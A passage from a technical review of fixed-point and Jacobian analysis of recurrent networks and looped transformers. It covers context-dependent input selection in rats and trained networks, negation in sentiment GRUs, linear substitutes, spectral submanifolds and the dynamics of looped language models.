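| Direct input modulation | (0.5, 0.5) | (−0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Indirect input modulation | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, −0.5) | 0 | 0.63 | 0.99 |
| Selection-vector modulation | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0.63 | 0.99 |

With direct input modulation, the context effect is present from the start. With indirect input modulation and selection-vector modulation, it builds up gradually, and in this example at exactly the same rate. An experimenter who measures only the position along the line can therefore estimate how much of the effect comes from direct input modulation, but can't tell the other two mechanisms apart.

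Blocking the irrelevant feature completely is a special case of input modulation. If the irrelevant pulse in this example were (0, 0), half of the effect would be direct and half indirect. A feature can also be represented as strongly, or more strongly, when it is irrelevant. A pulse of (1, −1) is twice as long as (0.5, 0.5), but it has no lasting effect if the selection vector is (1, 1). Pagan and colleagues use a similar case to argue that a weak signal in the irrelevant context is not reliable evidence of early filtering.

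This division into three components requires the line to have the same direction in both contexts. If the direction changes, the analysis needs four components. The boundary between direct and indirect input modulation also depends on how the analyst scales the neurons. Normalising each neuron's firing rate can change which directions are perpendicular to the line, and so move part of the effect from one kind of modulation to the other.

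### A thousand networks and seven rats

Pagan and colleagues trained rats on a version of the task that used sounds. For 1.3 seconds, a rat heard randomly timed pulses at a rate of 40 per second. Each pulse came from the left or the right and had a high or low frequency. In the location context, the rat had to turn towards the side with more pulses. In the frequency context, it had to turn right if most pulses were high and left if most were low. Since the researchers knew when each pulse occurred, they could use regression to estimate the neural response to a single pulse.

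They also trained 1,000 networks of 100 tanh units on this task, from different random initial weights. For each context, they linearised each network in firing rates around the fixed point where its output was closest to zero. The networks clustered near pure selection-vector modulation. Linearising in firing rates allows input modulation, so this result did not follow from the choice of variables, as the 2013 result had.

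The researchers demonstrated this by building networks with any mixture of the three mechanisms they wanted. They started from a trained network and changed only the weights through which the pulses enter. Between pulses, the fixed points depend on the recurrent weights, the biases and the context signal, but not on these input weights. The slopes, the lines and the selection vectors therefore stay the same. Selection-vector modulation, for instance, becomes

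$$\Delta s\cdot\bar D\,b,$$

where D̄ is the average slope matrix. This is a weighted sum of the entries of b, and so are the two kinds of input modulation. Choosing a mixture then means solving a few linear equations for 100 weights, including one that makes the irrelevant pulse's lasting effect zero.

The engineered networks did the task well whichever mixture they used, and their trial-averaged activity resembled the recordings from rats and monkeys. This weakens the common argument that if a trained network's averaged activity resembles the brain's, the two select inputs in the same way.

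To find out what the rats did, Pagan and colleagues analysed 3,495 neurons from two frontal areas in seven animals. They projected the response to a pulse onto the choice axis, the direction along which activity best predicted the rat's decision. This axis differed by only 1.6 degrees on average between the contexts. They then tested whether the difference between the responses to relevant and irrelevant pulses was immediate or grew with time.

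All the rats performed well, but the results varied a great deal from rat to rat, and even between location and frequency in the same rat. The rats therefore seem to differ in how much they rely on direct input modulation. The researchers could not measure the selection vectors, so they could not tell how much of the rest comes from indirect input modulation and how much from selection-vector modulation.

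The theory also predicts that rats whose neurons show a gradual context effect will distinguish relevant from irrelevant pulses less well near the end of the trial, because the effect has too little time to develop fully before the decision. In the example above, a pulse half a time unit before the decision produces only 39 per cent of the final difference under selection-vector modulation, but all of it under direct input modulation.

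The slopes of the neural and behavioural effects had a correlation of −0.73. The neural measure used pulses from the first half of the stimulus and the behavioural measure used pulses from the second half, so a shared error in estimating the same pulses can't explain the correlation. The sample is small, with two features from each of seven rats.

The monkey recordings do not establish which mechanism the animals used. In *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, one successful model changed the recurrent dynamics with context, and the other subtly changed the inputs.

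### What the connections allow

Zhang, Feng and Min (2025), in *Elucidating the selection mechanisms in context-dependent computation through low-rank neural network modeling*, asked what kind of connections each mechanism needs. They built the connection matrix from a small number R of patterns:

$$W = \frac1N\sum_{k=1}^{R} m_k n_k^{\top}.$$

Each term takes the dot product of the network's activity with n_k and feeds the result back along m_k. If the patterns are linearly independent, R is the rank of the matrix.

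With a single pattern, the selection vector can't turn in firing rates, because

$$n^{\top}DW = \frac{n^{\top}Dm}{N}\,n^{\top}.$$

The vector n is a left eigenvector of DW whatever the slopes are. Zhang and colleagues trained 100 rank-one networks of 512 units. The networks solved the task through input modulation, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that selection-vector modulation requires a higher rank.

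That conclusion, which Pagan and colleagues share, holds only when the network's state is described in firing rates. In activations, the left eigenvector is Dn, which changes direction when the slopes change. The two-unit network with all weights equal to 1 has rank one, yet in activations its context effect is pure selection-vector modulation. The rank therefore limits what an analyst will find in firing rates, but even a rank-one network can ignore the irrelevant feature.

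At higher ranks, a feature can reach the decision through an intermediate pattern. Zhang and colleagues designed a family of networks in which a relevant pulse has a lasting effect of α + βη. Here α is the strength of the direct route, β the strength of the step from the input to the intermediate pattern, and η the strength of the step from there to the decision. When the feature is irrelevant, α and η fall to zero and β stays the same. The selection vector is

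$$n_{\mathrm{decision}} + \eta\,n_{\mathrm{intermediate}},$$

up to a scaling factor, so it turns when η changes. In this family, input modulation is α and selection-vector modulation is βη. With α = 0.2, β = 1 and η = 0.6, for example, three quarters of the effect is selection-vector modulation.

One of their networks, with 30,000 units and rank three, has α = 0. The features reach only one third of the units, and the context signal changes the slopes only in the other two thirds. The units that receive the features therefore have the same slopes in both contexts, so the network uses pure selection-vector modulation in activations as well as in firing rates.

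The intermediate pattern leaves a trace in the activity. After a brief pulse, the activity along the input pattern decays at once, while the activity along the intermediate pattern follows

$$\beta\,\frac{t}{\tau}\,e^{-t/\tau},$$

which rises, peaks after one time constant τ and then fades. In these networks τ is 100 milliseconds. Units with such a delayed peak could therefore be a sign of selection-vector modulation.

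To see whether these ideas apply to networks without a rank limit, Zhang and colleagues trained 2,000 networks of 128 units, using 20 different strengths of a penalty on large weights. They kept the networks with a leading eigenvalue within 0.05 of zero in both contexts, and measured the effective dimension of the connections,

$$\sum_i \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2},$$

where σ₁ is the largest singular value of W. This is 1 for a rank-one matrix and grows as more patterns become important. Its rank correlation with the share of selection-vector modulation was 0.92.

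Stronger penalties produced connections closer to rank one, and so more input modulation. So the cluster Pagan and colleagues found near pure selection-vector modulation may depend partly on how they trained their networks.

A measure based only on activity, the share of variance in short-lived patterns beyond the main one, did nearly as well, with a correlation of 0.90. But Zhang and colleagues warn that it may fail in brain recordings, because activity unrelated to the task can add the same kind of variance. They also built two networks with identical activity, one that used input modulation and one that used selection-vector modulation. To tell them apart, an experimenter would need to perturb the networks or know something about their connections.

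## Testing the inferred mechanism

A mechanism inferred from fixed points and Jacobians is a hypothesis about the full nonlinear network. The easiest test is whether the linear approximations predict the network's states. For a stronger test, an analyst can look for behaviour that the mechanism can't explain, remove the parts it depends on, or rebuild it from scratch to see whether it performs as well as the network.

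### Replacing the network with linear pieces

The linear substitute that Sussillo and Barak built for the running-average network (see the section on searching) had a mean squared error of 0.0067 for the new value and 0.074 for the previous one. If the values were uniform between −1 and 1, a substitute that always output 0 would have an error of about 0.33, so the linear substitute leaves unexplained about 2 per cent of the variation in the new value and 22 per cent in the previous one.

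Because the comparison covered single pulses, it doesn't show how quickly errors would build up over a series of them.

Maheswaranathan and colleagues ran a similar test on their sentiment LSTM. At each word, they started from the network's true state and predicted the next state using the linearisation around the nearest fixed point. The distance between the predicted and true next states was around 10 per cent of the length of the true next state.

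Whether a 10 per cent error is small depends on how far the state moves at each step. If the state has length 10 and a word moves it by 1, a model that predicts no movement is also wrong by about 10 per cent. Dividing the error by the length of the step would show whether the linear dynamics predict the state better than that model does.

When they let the linear system run on from its own predictions, the errors accumulated and the trajectories diverged. On a line attractor this is almost unavoidable, because the line preserves errors as faithfully as it preserves evidence. Suppose each step adds the same small error ε to a mode with a time constant of 1,000 tokens. After a 175-word review, the total error is

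$$\sum_{k=0}^{174} \varepsilon\, e^{-k/1000} \approx 161\,\varepsilon.$$

If the errors are random and independent, they partly cancel, and the typical total is about 12ε. In a mode with a time constant of 2 tokens, even identical errors never add up to more than 2.6ε.

The linearised LSTM also classified reviews much worse than the original, so a linear system taken from the Jacobians can't replace the LSTM over a whole review. The LSTM may still have a line attractor, since small errors along a real one would also make classification worse.

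Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained a linear model directly on the task, and it was only about 3 per cent worse than the LSTM. Linear dynamics can therefore handle most of the task, and the researchers attribute the linearised LSTM's failure to approximation errors. But the directly trained model learned its own weights, so its success is not evidence about how the LSTM works.

### What a linear account cannot do

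A linear recurrent network can't handle negation, however well we train it. Its final output is the sum of one contribution from each word, and each contribution depends only on the word and its position. Putting "not" before the last word of a review therefore changes the score by the same amount whether that word is "good" or "bad", but it should lower the score for "good" and raise it for "bad".

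The gated networks did slightly better than word counts on Yelp, which suggested that they could handle phrases like "not bad". In 2020, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo looked for the mechanism in their best Yelp network, a GRU with a test accuracy of 95.84 per cent.

Shuffling the words of each test review lowered the GRU's accuracy by about 4 percentage points. This drop probably exaggerates how much the network gains from word order, because shuffling also puts "not" in front of words it didn't originally modify. A classifier that ignores order scored 93.57 per cent, only 2.3 points below the GRU. Either way, the network was using word order in a way that a line attractor doesn't explain.

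### Words that change other words

To see how a network might handle negation, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo trained another GRU on an artificial language whose rules they knew. Its ordinary words have values from −2 to 2. One modifier acts like "extremely" and doubles the value of the next word. Another acts like "not" and reverses the sign of the next four words. The network read random strings of 50 words and had to output the running total after each word.

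The network stored the total on a line attractor. The modifiers pushed the state off the line instead of along it, and the state stayed off for one step after "extremely" and four steps after "not". While the state was off the line, the network responded differently to ordinary words.

Two equations are enough to show the idea. Let s be the position along the line and m the distance from it:

$$s(t+1) = s(t) + (1+m(t))\,v, \qquad m(t+1) = \tfrac12 m(t) + u.$$

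Ordinary words have a value v, for example 1 for "good", −1 for "bad" and 0 for "the". Modifiers instead have a value u, for example 1 for "extremely" and −2 for "not".

| Phrase | m when the last word arrives | Change in s |
|---|---|---|
| good | 0 | 1 |
| extremely good | 1 | 2 |
| not good | −2 | −1 |
| not bad | −2 | 1 |
| not the the good | −0.5 | 0.5 |

Linearising at a fixed point misses this mechanism. With no input, the recurrent Jacobian on the line is

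$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1/2 \end{pmatrix},$$

so m looks like a mode that fades within a few steps and never affects s. Its real effect comes from the product m·v, which is a quadratic term. We can see it by comparing input Jacobians at different states. The effect of v on s is 1 on the line and −1 straight after "not".

The trained GRU worked similarly. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo computed the input Jacobian at the state just after a modifier and used it to predict the effect of the next word on the output. On average, the prediction was 92 per cent of the true effect. They also used the angles between the state's displacement and the left eigenvectors of the recurrent Jacobian to link "extremely" to a single mode that decayed very fast, and "not" to an oscillating pair. Removing these components from the state just after the modifier abolished its effect, even when three neutral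 words separated "not" from "bad".

### Finding modifiers in real reviews

In real reviews, the analyst doesn't know in advance which words the network treats as modifiers. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo therefore took a point h\* on the Yelp network's line attractor and let the network read one word, which moved it to a new state h_mod. They then measured how much the input Jacobian had changed:

$$\Delta J^{\mathrm{inp}} = J^{\mathrm{inp}}(h_{\mathrm{mod}}) - J^{\mathrm{inp}}(h^*).$$

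They did this for the 10,000 most common words and measured each change as the square root of the sum of its squared entries. A small share of words produced far larger changes than the rest. Those above an arbitrary cutoff of 0.1 included "not", "never", "very" and "definitely", but also "two", "worst" and "poisoning". This measure counts every change in how the units respond to words, even changes that don't affect the output, so some of the odder words may not be modifiers in any useful sense.

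After "not" or "extremely", the state took 5 to 10 steps to return to the line. The usual plots of the network's trajectories did not show these detours because they did not appear in the top two principal components (the two directions in which the activity varies most). Two other directions accounted for 96.2 per cent of the variance among the states that follow modifiers. In the plane defined by these two directions, words like "not" push the state to one side and words like "extremely" push it to the other.

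The effects of modifiers fade with average time constants of 2.6 tokens along the first component and 4.3 along the second. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo take this to mean that modifiers act for tens of tokens, but that seems too long, because only 2 per cent of the effect along the first component and 10 per cent along the second remain after 10 tokens.

To see what a modifier does to particular words, they computed

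$$w^{\top}\,\Delta J^{\mathrm{inp}}\,x$$

for 100 positive and 100 negative words x, where w holds the output weights. They call the resulting set of 200 numbers a barcode. For "the", the values were close to zero. For "extremely", positive words became more positive and negative words more negative, and for "not" both shifts were reversed.

The barcodes also reflected how people write reviews, where "zero" and "five" usually come immediately before "stars". The word "stars" had a large value for the faster direction and almost none for the slower one. As this word order would suggest, "zero" and "five" pushed the state only along the faster direction.

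A barcode measures the effect on the output at the next step, but part of each word's immediate effect fades. To measure how a modifier changes what the network retains, an analyst would need to replace w with the left eigenvector of the slow mode.

### The beginning and end of a review

This fading gives extra weight to the last words of a review. A word like "awesome" moves the output a long way at first, but part of the movement disappears over about 50 tokens. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo traced most of the fading part to two modes, with time constants of about 7 and 20 tokens. When a word comes near the end, the review finishes before this part has faded. Unlike negation, this effect is linear, and the modes appear in the Jacobian at the fixed points. The 2019 analysis missed the effect because it covered only the slowest mode.

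The first words get extra weight in a different way. Training also sets the network's initial state, which was far from the line attractor. The initial state's barcode resembled that of "extremely", so the network processes the opening of every review as if it followed an intensifier.

### Removing part of the state

If the network handles modifiers through a few directions in its state, removing those directions should destroy negation and emphasis and leave the simple adding-up of words intact. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo tested this by removing the state's component in a three-dimensional modifier subspace after every step:

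$$h \;\leftarrow\; h - MM^{\top}h,$$

where the columns of M are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the subspace. They compared three short reviews that were alike except that one had intensifiers and one had negations. The intact network gave them clearly different scores. After the removal, it treated all three in nearly the same way, but it still registered the positive words. Across the whole test set, accuracy fell about as much as it did after shuffling.

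Removing a random three-dimensional subspace, as a control, had a negligible effect. This is a weak control, because a random subspace contains very little of the network's activity. In a network of 256 units, it would contain 3/256 of the variance on average, or just over 1 per cent. Removing three directions with as much variance as the modifier subspace would be a fairer comparison. The selective effect of removing the modifier subspace is more convincing, since the network stopped responding to modifiers but could still add up ordinary words.

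Setting a component to zero may also cause damage unrelated to modifiers, because it moves the whole line attractor if the line has a nonzero component in the subspace. Resetting the component to its value at a nearby point on the line would avoid this.

They tested the effects at the beginning and end of reviews separately. Removing a two-dimensional modifier subspace from the initial state alone lowered accuracy by 0.17 per cent on the test set (68 reviews) and 0.23 per cent on the training set (1,150 reviews). Removing a random two-dimensional subspace made no difference. They removed the emphasis at the end by adding 50 empty tokens to each review, which gave the fading part time to disappear. This lowered accuracy by 0.05 per cent on the test set (20 reviews) and 0.2 per cent on the training set (1,000 reviews).

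These effects are tiny, and a net loss of 20 test reviews is weak evidence on its own. If the padding changed more than about a hundred classifications in total, that loss could easily be due to chance. The training set gives a clearer result because it is much larger, but the network had already learned from those reviews.

### Rebuilding the classifier

Removing a part can show that the network needs it, but not that the analyst has understood everything important. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo therefore tried to build a simple classifier that used only the mechanisms they had found.

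They first summarised how the input Jacobian changes away from the line:

$$J^{\mathrm{inp}}(h_{\mathrm{mod}}) \approx J^{\mathrm{inp}}(h^*) + \sum_{p=1}^{P}\left[(h_{\mathrm{mod}}-h^*)\cdot m_p\right]A_p.$$

Each m_p is a direction in state space and each A_p is a fixed matrix. The dot product gives the strength of the modification, and A_p gives its effect on each word. The 1 + m in the two-equation example is the simplest case. One term captured 83 per cent of the variation across modifiers, two captured 96 and three captured 98.

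They then added the same idea to a bag-of-words model, which gives each word a fixed weight β and adds up the weights. In the simplest extension, a modifier that appeared k words earlier changes the weight to

$$\beta\left(1+\alpha e^{-k/\tau}\right),$$

where training sets the strength α and the time constant τ of each modifier. An α near −2 makes a negator and a positive α makes an intensifier. More flexible versions give each word additional weights that come into play only after a modifier. The beginning and end of a review can act as modifiers too.

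The parameter counts in the table assume a vocabulary of 90,000 words. The fourth column shows what fraction of the gap between word counts and the GRU each model closes.

| Added to the word counts | Extra parameters | Yelp accuracy | Share of gap closed | IMDB accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 93.57% | 0% | 89.47% |
| Beginning and end | 4 | 93.99% | 19% | 89.57% |
| Beginning and end, with additional word weights | about 180,000 | 94.37% | 35% | 89.60% |
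| 400 modifiers | 800 | 94.76% | 52% | 89.90% |
| 400 modifiers, with additional word weights | about 271,000 | 95.40% | 81% | 90.68% |
| All of these | about 451,000 | 95.63% | 91% | 90.75% |
| (GRU, for comparison) | | 95.84% | 100% | 89.63% |

The full model closes 91 per cent of the gap on Yelp, but the smaller models are better evidence for the mechanism. A model with hundreds of thousands of extra weights might improve for many reasons, but it is much harder to explain how 800 extra parameters could close half the gap unless modifiers matter in roughly the proposed way.

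On IMDB, the GRU was barely more accurate than a model based on word counts, so there was almost no gap between them to close. The rebuilt model beat the GRU by more than a percentage point but did worse than an LSTM, which reached 91.59 per cent.

The rebuilt model and the GRU may also classify reviews differently despite their similar accuracy. Their error rates on Yelp are 4.37 and 4.16 per cent, so they could disagree on anywhere from 0.2 to 8.5 per cent of reviews. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo trained the rebuilt model to predict the correct answers, not the GRU's outputs. Comparing the two models' outputs review by review would be a stricter test of whether they use the same mechanism.

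Shuffling the words hardly changed the accuracy of a vanilla recurrent network, which also had no clear modifier subspace. An LSTM, which did use word order, had a modifier subspace much like the GRU's.

### Training the approximation with the network

Smith and colleagues trained the linear substitute and the network together to limit the build-up of errors and avoid choosing a fixed point at each step. They call the result a Jacobian switching linear dynamical system.

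The substitute has its own state a. At each step, a small additional network E takes this state and proposes a point e to linearise around. The substitute then takes one linear step, using the Jacobians of the original network at e:

$$e_t = E(a_{t-1}), \qquad a_t = e_t + J^{\mathrm{rec}}(e_t)\,(a_{t-1}-e_t) + J^{\mathrm{inp}}(e_t)\,(x_t-x^*).$$

Here x\* is the constant input for the linearisation, usually zero or the context signal. Training adjusts both networks at once to reduce a weighted sum of four quantities:

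- the original network's error on the task
- the substitute's error on the task
- the squared speed of the original network at each proposed point, Σ|e_t − F(e_t, x\*)|²
- the squared distance between the two states, Σ|a_t − h_t|²

The third term pushes E's outputs towards fixed or slow points, and usually needs the largest weight. In the three-bit memory task, the four weights were 3, 1, 100 and 10.

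Smith and colleagues compared ordinary linearisation around the nearest fixed point with a substitute model trained jointly with the network. They trained ten networks for each method. The substitute had a much smaller error, even though it ran through whole 25-step trials without correction while the ordinary method restarted from the true state at every step. This held for both the three-bit memory task and a task in which context determined which of two inputs to add up.

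Joint training can change the mechanism the analyst wanted to explain. An ordinary GRU trained on the three-bit memory task had stable fixed points with saddles between them. After joint training, the eight memory states and the points between them were only marginally stable. The same change occurred when Smith and colleagues started joint training from the weights of an ordinary trained GRU.

The new mechanism is easy to interpret. At each of the eight points, the leading left eigenvectors respond almost exclusively to inputs that would flip a bit. In the state (−1, 1, −1), for example, a pulse of +1 on the first input has a large effect, and a pulse of −1 has almost none. But this mechanism doesn't explain how the ordinary GRU works. In the context task, by contrast, joint training left the fixed points roughly unchanged.

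They also applied the method to recordings of 202 neurons from a monkey reaching through mazes, over 2,296 trials in 108 conditions. The recurrent network was part of LFADS, a larger model that infers underlying activity from recorded spikes. The proposed points varied slightly, but the eigenvalues and eigenvectors were the same at every step of every trial, so a single linear system could describe the model's dynamics for all the movements. Its main rotation frequencies closely matched those from an established method for finding rotations in neural data.

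Smith and colleagues suggest using the method to find the limits of fixed-point analysis, since the substitute should fail only when no switching between linearisations can describe the network. But it could also fail because training went badly. A success needs checking too, because E is itself nonlinear. If e shifts a little with every change in the state, E may do part of the computation, and the Jacobians won't show it. An analyst should therefore check how many distinct linear systems the substitute uses. To study an existing network without changing it, they could freeze its weights and train only E, although the approximation might then be less accurate.

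### Adding nonlinear terms

The curved surface that Marraffa and colleagues fitted to the supposed ring attractor is a spectral submanifold. This is the smoothest curve or surface that passes through the fixed point along chosen modes and that trajectories never leave. If the chosen modes are the slow or unstable ones, nearby states quickly settle onto the surface, and the motion on it describes the network's later behaviour.

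The saddle in the first section's two-variable system shows how this works. Its growing mode has the eigenvalue 0.366 and points along (1, 0.366). The linear approximation predicts that a state leaving the saddle keeps going forever. To do better, write h₂ as a polynomial in h₁,

$$h_2 = a h_1 + c h_1^3 + \dots,$$

where symmetry rules out the even powers. Substituting this into the two equations of motion and matching powers of h₁ gives a² + a = ½ and c = a²/(1 + 4a), so a = 0.366 and c = 0.054. The motion along the curve is then

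$$\frac{dh_1}{dt} = (1-h_1^2)\,h_2 \approx 0.366\,h_1 - 0.312\,h_1^3.$$

This polynomial has attractors at h₁ = ±1.08, and including the next term moves them to ±1.03. The true attractors are at ±1, so the polynomial approximates their locations using only derivatives at the saddle.

The method fails if the eigenvalues are in certain whole-number ratios. The denominator 1 + 4a is the decaying eigenvalue subtracted from three times the growing one. In a system where one eigenvalue is three times the other, the corresponding denominator would be zero and the equation might have no solution.

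For large networks, Marraffa and colleagues use a program called SSMLearn, which fits the polynomials to simulated trajectories:

1. Find a fixed point and compute the eigenvalues of its Jacobian.
2. Choose the slowest or unstable modes, preferably with a clear gap between them and the rest.
3. Simulate the network from many starting states and discard the initial part of each run.
4. Fit one polynomial for the shape of the surface and another for the motion on it.
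5. Compare the predictions with new simulations.

One test used a 100-unit network trained on the motion-or-colour task. With the evidence held constant, the network had two attractors, one for each choice, with an unstable fixed point between them. A fifth-order polynomial in a single variable predicted new trajectories with an error of about 0.03. Changing the evidence moved the unstable point along the curve, so that the starting state was on the side of the correct choice.

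With the evidence switched off, the supposed line attractor was a slow curve leading to one stable fixed point. For some strengths of evidence, the input's direct push along the curve was towards the wrong choice, yet the network still chose correctly. Marraffa and colleagues conclude that the direction of the input alone doesn't determine the decision.

This contradicts the selection-vector account less directly than it may seem. That account describes how brief or fluctuating evidence moves the network's state when the average input is near zero. Here the evidence is constant throughout the decision, which changes the fixed points. The right description therefore depends on the inputs the network receives.

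Their second network, also with 100 units, generates sine waves. The fixed point has one unstable pair of modes, and a sixth-order polynomial on the corresponding surface has a stable limit cycle. For a target of 1.9 Hz, the reduced model cycled at 1.92 Hz and the full network at 1.91 Hz. The reduced model also gives the size of the cycle, an advantage over linearisation. The error in the predicted trajectories was much larger, at about 0.5. This may be because two oscillations with slightly different frequencies gradually get out of step, even if their cycles have nearly the same shape.

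This method leaves the network unchanged, which is an advantage over joint training. But the analyst has to choose the number of modes and the order of each polynomial, and run enough simulations to fit and check them. The theory also assumes a smooth update, so it doesn't directly cover rectified linear units. And a polynomial can be badly wrong outside the region where the analyst fitted it.

The choice of modes matters most when a task depends on short-lived activity. In the sentiment network, a model built only on the slowest mode would reproduce the line attractor but not negation, because activity along the directions that carry "not" fades within a few words. The input also changes with every word, so a model with a constant input would miss how "not" changes the effect of the next word.

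## Models that loop over depth

In the networks described so far, each update of the state corresponds to a step in time, such as the next word or the next pulse. A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, normally passes its input once through a stack of different layers. A looped transformer sends it through the same layers several times, so each step is another pass through the layers rather than a step in time. This adds computation without adding weights. *Loop the Loopies!* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the loop counts of three such language models: 2 for its own Loopie, 4 for Ouro and 32 for Huginn.

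This makes it much easier to choose the input for a fixed-point search, because the text stays the same from one loop to the next. Most looped models feed the input in again at every loop, so the update is h(t+1) = F(h(t), x) with x constant. Each prompt then defines its own system with its own fixed points. If the input changes slightly, differentiating h\* = F(h\*, x) shows how far a fixed point moves:

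$$\Delta h^* \approx (I-J^{\mathrm{rec}})^{-1}J^{\mathrm{inp}}\,\Delta x.$$

Some models, including Ouro, use the input only as the starting state. *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (Labovich, 2026) proves that for almost all weights the fixed points of such a loop are isolated, so the input can affect only which of these points the loop reaches. A slow manifold could still hold information about the input for a few loops. In Labovich's experiments, small models that received the input only at the start scored 0 per cent on running sums of bits when trained on 32-bit sequences and tested on 512-bit ones.

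### Jacobians too large to write down

The state of a looped transformer contains a vector for every token. With 1,000 tokens and vectors of length 2,048, the state has about 2 million numbers. The recurrent Jacobian would have about 4 trillion entries and take up 17 terabytes at 32-bit precision.

An analyst can avoid forming the matrix by computing only its products with vectors. The Jacobian-vector product is

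$$Jv = \lim_{\varepsilon\to 0}\frac{F(h+\varepsilon v,x)-F(h,x)}{\varepsilon},$$

and software can compute it exactly in a single run of the update. The vector-Jacobian product, Jᵀu, comes from the backward pass that training already uses.

Power iteration finds the leading eigenvalue from these products. It starts with a random vector, multiplies it by J, rescales it to length 1, and repeats. Each multiplication stretches the vector's component along the leading right eigenvector more than the others, so the vector turns towards that eigenvector and the stretch per step approaches the eigenvalue's magnitude. Using Jᵀ instead gives the left eigenvector, and alternating between J and Jᵀ gives the largest singular value. If the leading eigenvalues are a complex pair, the vector keeps turning, and the analyst has to average the stretch over many steps.

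Non-normal matrices need patience. Take

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 5 \\ 0 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix},$$

and start from (0, 1). The vector stretches by a factor of 5.1 in the first step, 1.00 in the tenth and 0.91 in the hundredth. Stopping after ten steps would suggest a mode that never fades, although both eigenvalues are 0.9.

*When Recursive Models Finish Computing* (2026) uses ten iterations to compute the largest singular value, and describes two precautions. Training code often cuts off derivatives partway through the loop to save memory, so the analyst has to remove the cuts and check that the output is unchanged. The calculation also needs full 32-bit arithmetic, because faster approximations disturb the results. *SILVA Networks as Structured Implicit Layers and Vector Attractors* (2026) estimates the spectral radius using only vector-Jacobian products, which is possible because J and Jᵀ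 have the same eigenvalues.

*Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers* (Buehlmaier, 2026) also proves an exact shortcut for computing the eigenvalues in many language models. If each token can take in information only from itself and earlier tokens, the Jacobian is block triangular, so its eigenvalues are those of its diagonal blocks, which describe each token's effect on itself. In the example above, the analyst would need 1,000 matrices of size 2,048 × 2,048. The blocks that describe one token's effect on another don't enter this calculation, but they still affect the eigenvectors and any transient growth.

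### A fixed point that moves at every tick

The Continuous Thought Machine, which Darlow and colleagues introduced in 2025, is a recurrent network that examines one image over a fixed number of internal steps, called ticks. Hannagan (2026), in *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve*, analysed the published version for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. It has 4,096 neurons, runs for 50 ticks, and classified 72 per cent of a sample of 1,000 images correctly. At each tick:

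1. The network uses its memory to decide which of 196 image features to attend to.
2. One layer combines the result with the neurons' current activities.
3. Each neuron has its own small network, which turns the recent history of its input into its next activity.
4. The memory, a running average of the products of activities in thousands of pairs of neurons, takes in the new values.

The network reads its prediction from the memory, not directly from the activities.

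Hannagan froze the memory and the input histories at a given tick and repeatedly applied the resulting update to the activities. The iteration converged in 3,055 of 3,072 cases (256 images at 12 ticks each). Hannagan ran four of the 17 failures for 2,000 steps, and none of the four settled. Where the iteration converged, the spectral radius had a median of 0.15 and never exceeded 0.95, so every fixed point was an attractor. For 64 images at three ticks, Hannagan did 3,456 further runs from random states and from other images' states, and each ended at the fixed point already found for that image and tick.

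The largest singular value had a median of 3.2 and reached 74, so these attractors are strongly non-normal. Random pushes would not have revealed this, because a typical push shrank to about 7 per cent of its size in one step.

In normal operation the memory changes at every tick, and the fixed point moves before the state can reach it. The state's average distance was 41.4 from the current fixed point, 5.9 from the previous tick's, and 40.7 from the one before that. The state therefore follows the path of the fixed points one tick behind.

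This lag is mostly a consequence of fast convergence. Suppose the fixed point moves a distance d in a straight line at every tick, and each update shrinks the distance to its own fixed point by a factor r. The distance e to the previous fixed point then levels off where

$$e = r(e+d), \qquad\text{so}\qquad e = \frac{rd}{1-r}.$$

Hannagan reports a median movement of 37 per tick and, for the same cases, a median spectral radius of 0.14. These values imply that the state is 6 from the previous fixed point and 43 from the current one, close to the measured distances. The distance and direction of the fixed point's movement need a separate explanation.

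The memory is also part of the state, because the network carries it from one tick to the next, so freezing it is different from holding an input constant. A spectral radius of 0.15 means that a perturbation to the activities decays quickly while the memory is frozen. But in the running network the perturbation also enters the memory, which barely decays over 50 ticks. The Jacobian of the whole update, including the memory and histories, could have much slower modes.

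Little of the stability comes from learning. In the controls, an untrained machine also had a spectral radius below 1 at every fixed point, with a median of 0.05. With trained image features but an untrained recurrent part, the median was 0.24. Training did raise the ratio of the largest singular value to the spectral radius, from about 7 to about 23. Two smaller machines, with 128 neurons each, learned to classify handwritten digits and small photographs. Their spectral radii were 0.10 and 0.07, and their median singular values were only 0.49 and 0.36, so the machine can work without much transient growth on these easier tasks.

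### An explanation of the waves that failed

Darlow and colleagues had noticed slow waves of activity travelling across the neurons with no obvious cause. The Jacobian seemed to explain them. In its Schur form, nearly all the weight lies in one-way connections (the Henrici index is 0.99), so activity might pass down a hidden chain of neurons and appear as a wave.

In that case, neurons further down the chain should reach their peak later. Over 16 images, Hannagan found a median correlation of only −0.08 between a neuron's position in the chain and the time of its peak. This is probably because the Jacobian changes at every tick, and the chain changes with it. However, the test covers only one version of the chain. As Hannagan notes, the order of the eigenvalues in a Schur form is arbitrary, and a different order can give the neurons different positions.

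Sorting the neurons by the timing of the moving fixed point reproduces the wave, as expected given how closely the state follows the fixed point. This does not explain why the fixed point takes this path. When the network's attention query is held at its first value, 97 per cent of the movement remains, so attention is not the main cause. About 77 per cent of the movement is common to all images.

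These results come from one author's study of one trained network doing one task. Retraining the network from different random initial weights would show whether the path, the wave and the strong amplification are typical.

### Constant cycles through the layers

A looped transformer with several layers updates its state at each layer. If a full loop returns the state to where it started, the state after each layer also repeats from loop to loop, so the model cycles through one fixed point per layer. The Jacobian of the full loop has the same eigenvalues whichever layer the loop starts from, because moving a matrix from one end of a product to the other doesn't change the product's eigenvalues. An analyst can therefore measure stability at any layer, although the singular values may differ.

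In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) looked for such cycles in four language models working on 256 school mathematics problems. Huginn, Parcae and a looped version of Llama settled quickly. Their attention patterns settled too, so each layer did nearly the same thing in every later loop. Ouro was still drifting after 128 loops.

Ouro is the only one of the four models that doesn't feed the input in again. In models with random weights, every design without repeated input was unstable. But Ouro's arrangement of normalisation layers (which rescale the state) was unstable even with repeated input, so repeating the input might not be enough to make Ouro settle.

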